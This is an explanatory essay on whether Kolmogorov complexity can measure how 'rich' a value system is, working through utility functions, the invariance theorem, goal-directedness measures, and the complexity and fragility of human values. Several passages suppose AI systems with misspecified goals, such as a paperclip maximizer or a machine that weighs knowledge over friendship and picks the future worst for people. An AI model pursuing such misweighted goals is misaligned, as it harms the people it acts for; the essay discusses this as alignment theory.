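# Measuring how rich a value system is by its complexity or information content

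## What "richer values" could mean

Philosophers, science writers and AI researchers use the informal notion of a value system's richness to compare what different minds care about. People say that human values are richer than a wish for as many paperclips as possible, or that a mind far more intelligent than ours would develop richer values than ours. A value system here means what an agent cares about for its own sake and the trade-offs it makes between those things.

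Several measures might put a number on how rich a value system is. The simplest is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s as a measure of information. Others exclude the noise in an object and measure what remains, or count the different kinds of thing that a value system favours. None of them matches the everyday meaning of "rich" well. Kolmogorov complexity is an especially poor match because a value system that ranks outcomes in a random order gets the highest score, and hardly anyone would call such values rich.

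### Value systems and utility functions

The words "for its own sake" exclude things wanted only as a means to something else. An agent that wants paperclips will also want steel, electricity and probably money, but it would drop all three if it could get paperclips without them. It is easy to mistake a means for a value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose essays shaped much of this debate, and his co-editors give an example in *Complexity of value* (2016), an online encyclopedia entry. An agent that cares only about happiness may push for freedom, as long as a little more freedom makes people a little happier. If the same agent had great power, it would prefer a large number of brains at maximum happiness, an outcome that doesn't require freedom.

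Decision theorists write preferences down as a utility function (U), a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The attainable outcome with the highest number is the optimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and John Broome uses it for what is objectively better. Most decision theorists now use it only to describe preferences, so even an agent with pointless or horrible values can have a utility function. An agent that prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla is pursuing chocolate, not utility, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Utility function* points out.

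The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. In the Stanford article's example, a walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home when the chance of rain is 60%. She gives 10 to walking dry without the umbrella, 5 to walking dry with it, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. A walker with the second set of numbers minds getting wet less, relative to the nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

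Some changes to the numbers make no difference to the advice. Doubling the first walker's utilities and adding 3 gives 23, 13 and 3. Taking the umbrella is then worth 13 and going without it 11, so the advice is still to take it. The same holds for any change of the form *a*U + *b*, provided *a* is greater than zero; a negative *a* would reverse the order of preference. According to a companion article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique up to this kind of rescaling. U and 2U + 3 therefore express the same values on different scales, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures.

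Rescaling is a problem for measuring values by how long they take to write down. Multiplying every utility by a positive number with a million random decimals makes the written table enormous, but the agent's preferences don't change.

The richness of values is a property of the utility function, not of the outcome it ranks highest, and either can be more complex than the other. A rule that rates outcomes by how many distinct theorems somebody has proved in them fits on one line, but its best outcome would contain an extremely intricate collection of proofs. Conversely, someone with thousands of finely graded preferences about sounds may like silence best.

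### Three readings of "richer"

"Richer values" can mean values that take more information to describe, values that favour a greater variety of things, or simply better values. These meanings are easy to confuse, probably because the many concerns of an ordinary decent person are plausibly richer than a wish for paperclips in all three senses.

The length of a value system's description doesn't determine how much variety the system favours. "The more different kinds of thing exist, the better" takes one line to state and favours enormous variety, while a thousand pages of rules for stacking pebbles correctly favour only pebble stacks. And if Bentham was right that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for itself, then the best values have a very short description and contain no variety of ends.

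The claim that a more intelligent mind would have richer values can mean three things. If "richer" refers to description, the claim is that the shortest full statement of what the mind wants gets longer as the mind becomes more capable. That length is measured in bits, and a greater length doesn't imply better values. If "richer" refers to variety, the claim is that a more intelligent mind would favour more things, and more varied ones. A highly intelligent mind with a long and exact specification of one kind of object would be a counterexample. If "richer" means better, the claim is that intelligence improves values. Counting can't establish this without some standard of what is good, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, calls it into doubt.

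In Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the Pebblesorters are very sure of the claim in that last sense. They care only about building heaps of the correct size. They observe that clever civilizations have always agreed on more heaps than backward ones, that their less intelligent evolutionary cousins manage only heaps of 2 or 3, and that fish build none. They conclude that a superintelligent machine would immediately recognize correct heaps, so they build one without worrying about its goals. All of their evidence relies on their own standard of a better heap.

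Writers also shift from one reading of "richer" to another outside parables. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the science column Science Musings (2002), forecast a post-human future of "greater complexity, greater elegance, greater knowledge" and, at the end of the same list, "greater love". He was describing a future and not a value system, but evidence of greater complexity is not evidence of greater love.

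A commenter on *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes having a richer conception of a goal from having a different goal. A child and a chemist may both want clean water, even though the chemist has a far more detailed idea of it and can name hundreds of contaminants where the child can name perhaps two. An intelligent mind will surely know more about whatever it wants, but it takes a separate argument to show that it wants more, or wants something else.

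### Kolmogorov complexity

The description reading has the most developed mathematics. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently between 1960 and 1966. Take two strings of 64 binary digits:

```
01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101
10110010 00111010 11100001 01001101 01011110 10000110 00110111 11010010
```

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short description of the top one: "32 repetitions of '01'". The bottom one looks like a record of coin tosses, and the obvious way to describe it is to copy it out. Kolmogorov complexity makes the contrast exact. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

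K(x) = min { length(p) : program p prints x and halts }

The gap is small at 64 digits but grows quickly with length. Each doubling of the patterned string adds only about one bit to the count of repetitions, while each doubling of a random string doubles the length of its shortest program. Strings with some pattern and some chance fall in between. For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have a complexity of about 469,000 bits, by a formula in Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). They also warn against judging a string's complexity by how it looks. The digits of π look random, but a short program can produce any number of them.

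Hutter extends the definition of Kolmogorov complexity from strings to numbers, pairs and computable functions by fixing a standard way to encode them as strings. This makes it possible to speak of the Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the two complexities of any string, however long, differ by at most C. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by taking the shortest Java program that prints a string and putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of it. The result is a LISP program that prints the same string. The LISP complexity can therefore exceed the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every string. The same argument works in the other direction.

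How reassuring this is depends on the size of C, which the theorem doesn't specify. Grünwald and Vitányi call it "not very meaningful" to say that a single object's Kolmogorov complexity equals so many bits; the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) adds that C can be arbitrarily large in practice, which matters most for short strings. A programmer could design a language with a one-letter command that stands for a particular person's entire utility function. In that language, the person's values would have almost no complexity. The theorem would still hold, because C would have to be large enough to cover the command's definition. A gap of 5,000 bits between two value systems therefore means little if translating between two reasonable languages takes 100,000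 bits.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a threshold far larger than the combined length of both programs. Together, the two programs would be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction. K can still be approximated from above. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit on K, and a better compressor may lower it, but in general nobody can tell when the limit has reached the true value. Writing a short program for a value system therefore proves that the system is simple, but failing to find one, even after a long search, doesn't prove that none exists.

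Most long strings can be compressed very little or not at all. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than *k* bits. *Complexity of value* gives the example of 1,000-byte strings, of which fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. That is true, but the counting argument gives a much smaller limit. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹, or about one in 600 billion trillion, can shrink that much.

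Tossing a coin is therefore a good way to produce a string of very high complexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) describes the theory as both a measure of information content and a theory of randomness, in which a larger K means a more random text. This is a success for a theory of information, but it looks like a serious problem for a theory of rich values.

### Five test cases

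Five value systems make it possible to compare measures on the same material.

1. The *paperclip counter* ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. Its rule is one line plus a definition of "paperclip", and the definition is harder than it looks. Somebody has to settle whether a staple counts, or a single atom that happens to hold two sheets together.

2. The *random ranker* ranks 1,000 outcomes in an order that chance fixed, as if someone had drawn them from a hat. There is nothing inconsistent about it. If it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C, and it has an optimum like anyone else. Writing the order down takes about 8,530 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible orders, and almost certainly no much shorter program will do.

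3. The *plural valuer* is a person who values many goods, such as knowledge, friendship, beauty and pleasure, and trades them off. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a well-known list of things people value for their own sake, and it also has health, freedom, self-expression, adventure and a just distribution of goods on it. A single utility function for such a person is something of an idealization. There may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes, and a utility function forces one.

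4. The *reversed valuer* ranks everything in the opposite order to the plural valuer. To get its utility function, multiply the plural valuer's by −1. Its optimum is the attainable outcome that the plural valuer would most want to avoid.

5. The *elaborate arbitrary valuer* has a long, orderly and consistent code of rules about heaps of pebbles, and no other concern. It descends from the Pebblesorters but differs from them in one respect. Their heaps follow a short rule that they never managed to state: a heap is correct when its number is prime. They went to war over heaps of 1957 pebbles until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and 19 × 103 is 1957. The elaborate arbitrary valuer's code has no such key. It is long because there is a lot in it.

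### What a good measure should do

A measure of richness should not depend on notation. Rescaling U or switching programming languages doesn't change what an agent wants, so it shouldn't change the score. Kolmogorov complexity comes close to meeting this requirement if everyone uses the same scale, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, and if the differences in complexity are much larger than C.

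A measure of richness should give a low score to a system that values only the number of paperclips. This is a sanity check more than a principle. People use the word "richer" to contrast human concerns with something like a wish for paperclips, so a measure that scored the two equally would not be measuring richness in that sense.

A measure of how rich values are should not give a higher score for noise. *Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post by a user named Dmytry, shows how hard it is to meet this requirement while still using complexity. Dmytry suggests that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive sense of complexity. For example, happiness from intricate experience seems good, while happiness from a wire and a battery seems bad. He concedes that random data has high Kolmogorov complexity, but says the intuitive notion rates total noise and perfect regularity low,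 and certain patterns in between high. He has no definition of this notion, and one commenter suspects that it counts only the information Dmytry happens to find interesting.

If that suspicion is right, the measure fails another requirement, that we can define it without first deciding which values are good. If a measure's designer counts only the structure they find appealing, then finding that human values are rich shows only that a human approves of human values. It could not support any claim about what other minds would come to care about.

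This demand may conflict with the hope that drew many people to the subject, that a measure of richness would track worth. The plural valuer and the reversed valuer have the same structure, including every trade-off, and one extra instruction turns either utility function into the other. A measure that ignores good and bad has no obvious basis for distinguishing them, though few pairs of value systems could differ more in worth. Another commenter on Dmytry's post compares this to the way a person whose beliefs are all correct will have consistent beliefs, but making beliefs consistent does not make them correct. Similarly, the commenter says, the complexity of what humans value is "a result, not a cause".

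Among value systems that are already roughly right, those with higher scores might still tend to be better. But someone would first have to judge which systems are roughly right, and the measure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

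## The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function

The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function is the length of the shortest program that gives every outcome its utility. Write each outcome as a string x. Then:

K(U) = min { length(p) : given any outcome x, program p prints U(x) and halts }

The paperclip counter's program reads the description of an outcome, counts the paperclips in it and prints the total. The random ranker's program has to contain the whole ranking of outcomes.

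Some utility functions have no such program, because programs are finite strings and there are more functions than finite strings, as Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. But any value system that a computer could apply has a program, so the definition excludes little of practical interest.

Suzuki and Wang also show that it matters what one measures the complexity of. To find how short a complete explanation of an AI system can be, they had to use the average complexity of a single output given its input, because the complexity of the rule governing the system's environment didn't give the limit. For values, it is better to measure the complexity of the rule that produces the verdicts. Stating one outcome's place in a ranking of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the average complexity of a single verdict could never go much above that, however elaborate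 the values were.

### Choices inside the definition

K(U) has no definite value until someone chooses a language for describing outcomes. The string x could be a list of everyday facts, a catalogue of particles or a stream of camera images. Vanessa Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of agents, that standard models define utility over what an agent observes. But an agent may care about things it never observes, such as the number of paperclips in the observable universe or the number of people with malaria.

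If a program T translates particle descriptions into everyday ones, then a utility function over particles needs at most K(T) bits more than the same function over everyday facts, plus a small constant. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because everyday descriptions leave out the position of each atom, and a value system that depends on those positions can't be written over everyday facts.

Measuring this complexity also requires choosing how precise the utilities should be. A table that gives each of 1,000 outcomes a random utility between 0 and 1 takes about 10,000 bits at three decimal places and about 20,000 at six, but the extra digits don't seem to make the values twice as rich. A utility function defined by a formula, such as the square root of the number of paperclips, needs almost no extra bits for more digits because its program calculates them. One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is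 to borrow the standard Suzuki and Wang set for explanations and require a program that can compute the utilities to any requested precision. A formula then has a single complexity for all precisions, but no program can compute a table of endless random decimals.

Utility functions that express the same preferences can differ greatly in length. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare them to an active sentence and its passive counterpart, which have different forms and the same meaning. The natural remedy is to score preferences by their shortest form:

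K\*(U) = min { K(aU + b) : a > 0 }

Taking the minimum solves the problem of the multiplier with a million random decimals, because the long versions don't affect it. The minimum also works for a paperclip counter with no limit on the number of paperclips, where a scale from 0 to 1 would fail because there is no best outcome to set to 1. If only the order of outcomes matters, not the strength of preference, the minimum can be taken over all functions that give the same order. The complexity of the random table with six decimal places then drops from about 20,000 bits to about 8,529.

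The last choice is what data the program can use without counting them toward its length. The conditional complexity K(U | data) is the length of the shortest program that computes U given the data, which could be a dictionary, a physics textbook or a record of everything a person has ever done. Up to a small term, K(U) is at most K(data) + K(U | data), so if U is complex and K(U | data) is small, the data must be complex. If the data include U itself, the conditional complexity is nearly zero.

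A complete record of someone's behaviour may not be enough to determine what they want, even if we favour the simplest explanation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Both accounts fit the record, and they are about equally complex, because reversing both the reward and the planner in one account produces the other.

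Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour makes it harder to identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate accounts are among the shortest that fit the behaviour, and that a sensible account of the person's wants and biases is longer. One degenerate account gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another says that the person wants nothing and that the planner produces the same behaviour regardless. A program that extracts values from behaviour therefore needs extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and the bits that state them are part of K(U | behaviour).

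### Counting rankings

Ten outcomes have 10! = 3,628,800 possible strict orders. If each order has a number, specifying one takes log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits. The program also needs a routine for turning the number back into an order.

For example, take order number 2,000,000 of the outcomes A to J, counting from zero. Each choice of top outcome leaves 9! = 362,880 orders for the rest. Dividing 2,000,000 by 362,880 gives 5 with 185,600 left over, so the routine skips five outcomes and puts F first. Dividing 185,600 by 8! = 40,320 gives 4, so the routine skips four of the remaining nine and puts E second. It fills the other places in the same way. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings to 102,247,563, so specifying one takes about 26.6 bits.

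For 1,000 outcomes, specifying the order takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,529 bits. The routine is essentially the same as before, so its length stays constant. A routine of 100 characters, at eight bits each, takes 800 bits, which is more than 30 times the number needed to specify the order of ten outcomes but less than a tenth of the number needed for 1,000.

Hardly any ranking has a much shorter program, just as hardly any long string does. The proof uses *prefix-free* programs, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so the end of a program is never ambiguous. If a coin toss determines each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Because the programs are prefix-free, no sequence of tosses can produce two of them, so these chances add up to at most 1.

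Let N be the number of possible rankings, and consider those whose shortest program is less than log₂N − 10 bits long, a saving of more than 10 bits. The coin would produce each of these programs with a probability greater than 2¹⁰/N, or 1,024/N. If there were N/1,024 or more such rankings, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So fewer than one ranking in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Alphabetical order and the order by number of paperclips are among the exceptions, but a ranking picked at random will almost never be one.

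### The five test cases on this scale

The table gives approximate scores for strict rankings. The scores leave out the constant and don't count the list of outcomes, which every program can look up. The right-hand column extends each value system to a million outcomes. For the random ranker, this means drawing a new, longer order at random.

| Value system | 1,000 outcomes | 1,000,000 outcomes |
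|---|---|---|
| Paperclip counter | a very short rule, if the descriptions list paperclips | the same rule |
| Random ranker | 8,529 bits | 18.5 million bits |
| Plural valuer | the length of its rule, up to 8,529 bits | the length of its rule, up to 18.5 million bits |
| Reversed valuer | within a few bits of the plural valuer | within a few bits of the plural valuer |
| Elaborate arbitrary valuer | the length of its code, up to 8,529 bits | the length of its code, up to 18.5 million bits |

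The random ranker has the maximum score in both columns, even though its order may seem worthless. No ranking of 1,000 outcomes can score more than 8,529 bits plus the constant, because a program can always just list the order. If the plural valuer's full rule takes a million bits, a test with only 1,000 outcomes can't measure that.

A longer list of outcomes reveals more of the rule. Once the list is long enough, the plural valuer's score stops growing because the same rule covers each new outcome, while the random ranker needs new bits for every one. Comparisons therefore have to use the same outcomes. A random order of 1,000 outcomes takes a fixed 8,529 bits, and a person who can judge any situation described to them may well have a longer rule than that. The claim that human values need a long rule is a separate one, called the complexity-of-value thesis.

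Adding rules about pebbles raises the elaborate arbitrary valuer's K(U), and removing them lowers it. So for any plural valuer, some pebble code has about the same K(U).

### How long is "paperclip"?

The paperclip counter has a very short rule only if the outcome descriptions already mention paperclips. If they list particles instead, the program has to identify the paperclips, which is hard because they can be steel or plastic, straight or bent, and no single arrangement of atoms covers them all. The program could define paperclips by shape, but it would have to exclude hairpins, and a definition by function would have to describe paper and probably people who want to keep sheets of it together.

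Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip counter takes 50 bits to describe in everyday language and the plural valuer takes 5,000, or 100 times as many. If both also need the same million-bit translation from particles to everyday concepts, their scores become 1,000,050 and 1,005,000. The difference is still 4,950 bits, but the plural valuer now scores only about half a percent higher. If friendship and beauty instead need three million more bits of translation than paperclips do, nearly all of the difference comes from the translation.

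A change of language can reverse which of two value systems is more complex. A community of pebble-stackers might have one short word for each concept in the elaborate arbitrary valuer's code and no word for friendship. In their language, the code would be shorter than the plural valuer's rule. The invariance theorem allows this. Armstrong and Mindermann call the question of which languages are reasonable a long-standing open problem.

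The problem also arises in physics, in a milder form. Kosoy observes that scientists judge a theory's simplicity by its equations for particles, fields or strings, and that the same theory would be "horrifically complicated" as a set of equations for the colours that reach a person's retina. Physicists can at least use the most fundamental variables they know, but these are an awkward choice for describing values, since people don't seem to care about particles as such. Everyday language is also an awkward choice, because people coined short words for many of the things they care about, so human values will look simpler in a human language than in most others.

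For real value systems, the constant could easily be larger than the difference someone is trying to measure. A person's values are one object of fixed size, so their description never grows long enough for the constant to stop mattering.

### Complexity as a cost

Technical work uses K(U) both to grade goals and to penalize complex explanations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest Kolmogorov complexity as one way to measure how complex an AI agent's goal is. But their scale, which runs from GC.0 for no goal to GC.5 for unbounded goal complexity, instead rates agents on carrying out longer sequences of actions and breaking a goal into subgoals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, calls goal complexity "difficult to articulate" and contrasts turning off a light with acing a medical exam. Both goals are short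 to state and differ mostly in the work needed to reach them, which is a poor measure of how rich an agent's values are.

Measures of goal-directedness use K(U) more directly, giving less weight to more complex goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for estimating whether a system is better described as an agent or a mere device. The method can give each candidate utility function a starting weight of 2^(−λℓ), where ℓ is its description length and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a goal that takes 10 more bits to state than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

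Kosoy's own measure applies to a policy π, the rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, it is:

g(π) = sup over u and M of [ min { K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π by u } − K(u, M) ]

Here u is a candidate utility function, and M is a universal computer that represents the system's starting beliefs about the world. The value of each pair is the complexity of the simplest policy that would do at least as well as π by the standard of u, given those beliefs, minus the number of bits needed to state u and M. The policy's complexity shows how hard it is to do that well at u. The score is the highest value that any pair can reach.

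Suppose that the simplest program able to match a certain chess machine takes 50,000 bits, and that the goal of winning at chess, together with suitable beliefs, takes 2,000. The machine then scores at least the difference, 48,000. The machine also perfectly achieves the goal "do exactly what this machine does", but stating that goal takes about as many bits as the machine's policy, so the score for it is close to zero.

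A random policy can't do much better than that. As the online essay *Goals and short descriptions* notes, most lookup tables are incompressible. A table of random actions has high complexity, but generally no goal explains it more briefly than the table itself. Xu and Rivera accordingly report near-zero scores for random policies. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, by contrast scores infinity. Kosoy suggests reading a computable policy's score as the number of bits in its description that contribute to its agency.

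A more complex goal therefore raises the score only if it explains enough behaviour to offset the added complexity. Suppose that adding beauty to an account of what someone wants takes 500 bits. The addition raises the score only if matching the person's success then takes a policy more than 500 bits longer than before. A highly skilled paperclip maker could easily outscore a person with many concerns and little skill. The measure was not meant to rank values by richness, but unlike K(U) alone, it does not increase with extra detail in a utility function unless that detail affects what the agent does.

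Kosoy hopes to use the same idea to infer values from behaviour, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. The candidates are the utility functions that come closest to the maximum score, which excludes the contrived ones. It should also exclude the reverse of a skilled agent's utility function, since almost any simple policy would do as well by the reversed function. This relies on the agent being good at getting what it wants, so it is less reassuring for the losing chess player. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, up to small differences. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

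### What approximations can deliver

Nobody can compute Kosoy's measure directly, since it requires a search over all utility functions and all universal computers. Xu and Rivera use sparsity in place of simplicity, so a reward function counts as simpler if it gives rewards in fewer places. They generated 10,000 small random environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. Classifiers could distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward function from random ones, mainly by how often the policies stayed in the same state. The same classifiers could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In versions of the language model Llama 2, however, a classifier could tell from a model's internal activations whether its training signal was sparse (from one random token per text) or dense (from every token).

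Sparsity is only a rough proxy for having a short description. If 1,000 states are numbered from 1 to 1,000 and each state's reward equals its number, the reward function is as dense as possible, yet its rule takes only a few words to state. A function that assigns random rewards with three decimal places to 10 of the 1,000 states, and zero to the rest, is very sparse but takes nearly 180 bits to write down.

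A more general approach is to record a value system's verdicts on many outcomes and compress the file. The compressed size gives an upper limit on the system's complexity, but this limit can be far too high. For example, the Pebblesorters approve of 168 of the heap sizes from 1 to 1,000, namely the primes. A compressor that uses only the frequency of correct heaps needs about 650 bits for this list, and its output keeps growing as the list gets longer, whereas a program that tests for primes has a fixed length. Someone who relied on the compressor would therefore conclude that the Pebblesorters' values were much more complex than they are.

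*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) replaces algorithmic complexity with the prediction errors of a limited machine. This measure has the same weakness because it depends on the machine's abilities, which the paper accepts. Applied to values, it would rate the same value system as more complex when the predictor is weaker.

A fixed and limited language for goals can make exact complexity scores possible, because a computer can search through all the short descriptions in it. But some values may have no description in that language. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem of this kind about Markov rewards, which give points for each step according to the current situation and ignore what came before. Suppose that someone walks through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and finds a walk acceptable only if both turns go the same way. Left-left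 and right-right should then both score more than left-right and right-left. But the two acceptable walks together contain each of the four possible turns once, and so do the other two, so both pairs have the same total and the acceptable walks can't both score higher. A one-line program that takes the whole walk as input can express this preference, but no Markov reward can, however long its description.

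## What the complexity-of-value thesis says about richness

The complexity-of-value thesis is the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and can't be summed up in a few simple rules. Yudkowsky and others proposed it as a warning against giving a powerful AI a one-line goal such as "maximize happiness". It also seems to support the everyday view that human values are rich, since it implies that the values of someone who values many different things need a long description.

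*Complexity of value* states that a machine's utility function would need to contain a large amount of data for the machine to do the right thing without further information from people. The entry sets aside "meta" solutions, such as a machine that asks people about unclear cases, because these get the missing data from people. K(U | people), the complexity of the utility function given access to people, could be small even if K(U) is enormous. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky recommends that machines learn the details of human values from people.

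### Goods that don't reduce to one another

The usual starting point is Frankena's list of goods. Besides those already mentioned, the list includes life, truth, virtue, achievement, security and a good reputation, and it ends with "etc."

To test the claim that people want most of these only for the sake of one of the others, *Complexity of value* suggests looking for another way to get more of that one. If friendship mattered only for pleasure, a drug that gave slightly more pleasure than friends do would be a good replacement for them. Most people would probably refuse the exchange. An older LessWrong wiki entry, also called *Complexity of value*, makes a similar point about survival, which motivates countless human actions but is not all that people want.

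*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the claim that human values are irreducibly complex "false", because many values follow from others. An observer who knows what else a woman cares about can infer that she doesn't want the flu. Similarly, we can predict that people would want to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has expressed a view on. These inferences help predict what people want, but they mostly reduce the number of means that have to be listed separately. The complexity-of-value thesis is about ends, which may not follow from each other even when many other wants follow from them.

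Even so, the number of separate ends is a poor guide to complexity. Value pluralism, the view that there is more than one irreducible value, can be a short theory if there are only two values and both are easy to define. A hedonist recognizes only one value but still has to define pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* stresses that pluralism doesn't imply that every value system is equally true.

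Most of the bits probably come from the definitions. *Complexity of value* gives the example of someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The earlier answers don't settle the later questions, so each answer adds information.

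The entry contrasts this with reasoning about facts, which may have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for questions like where to find fruit, and people later used the same brains to work out general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that judges well on a few kinds of moral problem may still fail on others.

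*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that human values are often incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If so, there may be no correct rate of exchange between, say, beauty and justice for a program to contain, however long the program is. It also argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in the new situations an AI's own actions create. A very long description would have this problem too, unless people could keep revising it.

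### Fragility is a different claim

The fragility thesis is that leaving out even a small part of human values could lose most of what matters. The older wiki entry compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Complexity of value* gives the example of an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. If the missing 50 bytes contain the requirement that someone conscious experience the happiness, the result may have 0% of the value rather than 95%.

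Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes other losses of this kind. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay its best experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, might spend eternity feeling that it had found things out. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

How fragile a value system is depends on how its goods combine, not on how many bits it takes to describe. Suppose there are 20 goods, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value of a future is their average, losing one good completely lowers that value by at most 0.05. If it is their product, the same loss reduces it to zero, even though the two formulas are about equally long. Simple values can also be fragile. A wish to reach one particular ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits to state, but it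 fails if a single digit is wrong.

An error in the trade-offs can be as damaging as an omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions in 2020 under which leaving out one attribute always leads to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which catastrophe can happen with every attribute included. For example, suppose a person and a machine both value knowledge and friendship. The person gives friendship three times as much weight as knowledge, and the machine does the reverse. They can choose from four futures:

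| Future | Knowledge | Friendship | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The machine picks D, which is the worst of the four for the person. Yet both value systems contain the same goods and have almost the same complexity. The result also depends on which futures are available. If there were a future with 9 of each good, the person and the machine would both choose it.

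The value lost to a small error also depends on how much better the best futures are than merely pleasant ones. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organization Forethought, examines the view that near-best futures are a narrow target, measuring value on a scale from extinction to the best outcome. If that view is right, a 60–40 gamble between the best outcome and extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Forethought grants that this isn't intuitively obvious.

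### Good values may be complex without complex values being good

The complexity-of-value thesis implies that whatever is good by human standards takes many bits to specify. Inferring from this that whatever takes many bits to specify is good would be the converse error, like concluding that a phone directory is a great novel because great novels have many words.

The reversed valuer is a clear counterexample, since it is almost exactly as complex as the plural valuer. An elaborate arbitrary valuer with a long enough pebble code is another.

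If the thesis is true, we can rule out a value system with a low score, because one simple enough to fit on one line isn't good. A high score is very weak evidence that a system is good. Suppose that one value system in a million is good, that all the good ones are complex, and that 90% of all value systems are complex. Learning that a system is complex then raises the chance that it is good from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 900,000.

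If the thesis is right, an arbitrary complex value system is less likely to be good. If human values take 5,000 bits to specify, there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and someone who picked one at random would have almost no chance of getting human values or anything close to them. The more bits human values need, the smaller this chance becomes.

The word "richer" makes the converse error easy to miss because it can mean either "more complex" or "better". If someone says that human values are richer than the paperclip counter's, meaning that they take more bits to describe, a listener may hear "better" and agree, since human values are also better by human standards. Calling a machine's values richer than a person's because they take more bits to describe would then also sound like praise, although nobody has given a reason to think the machine's values are good. Yudkowsky doesn't make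 this mistake. *Value is Fragile* argues that changing human values for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion is in human brains.

### Why human values might be complex

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how a simple process could have produced complicated values. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, roughly how many copies of themselves they leave. But animals can't foresee that eating fat now will help them survive the winter and breed in the spring, so they evolved rewards for more immediate things, such as the taste of food, that tended to go along with having more descendants.

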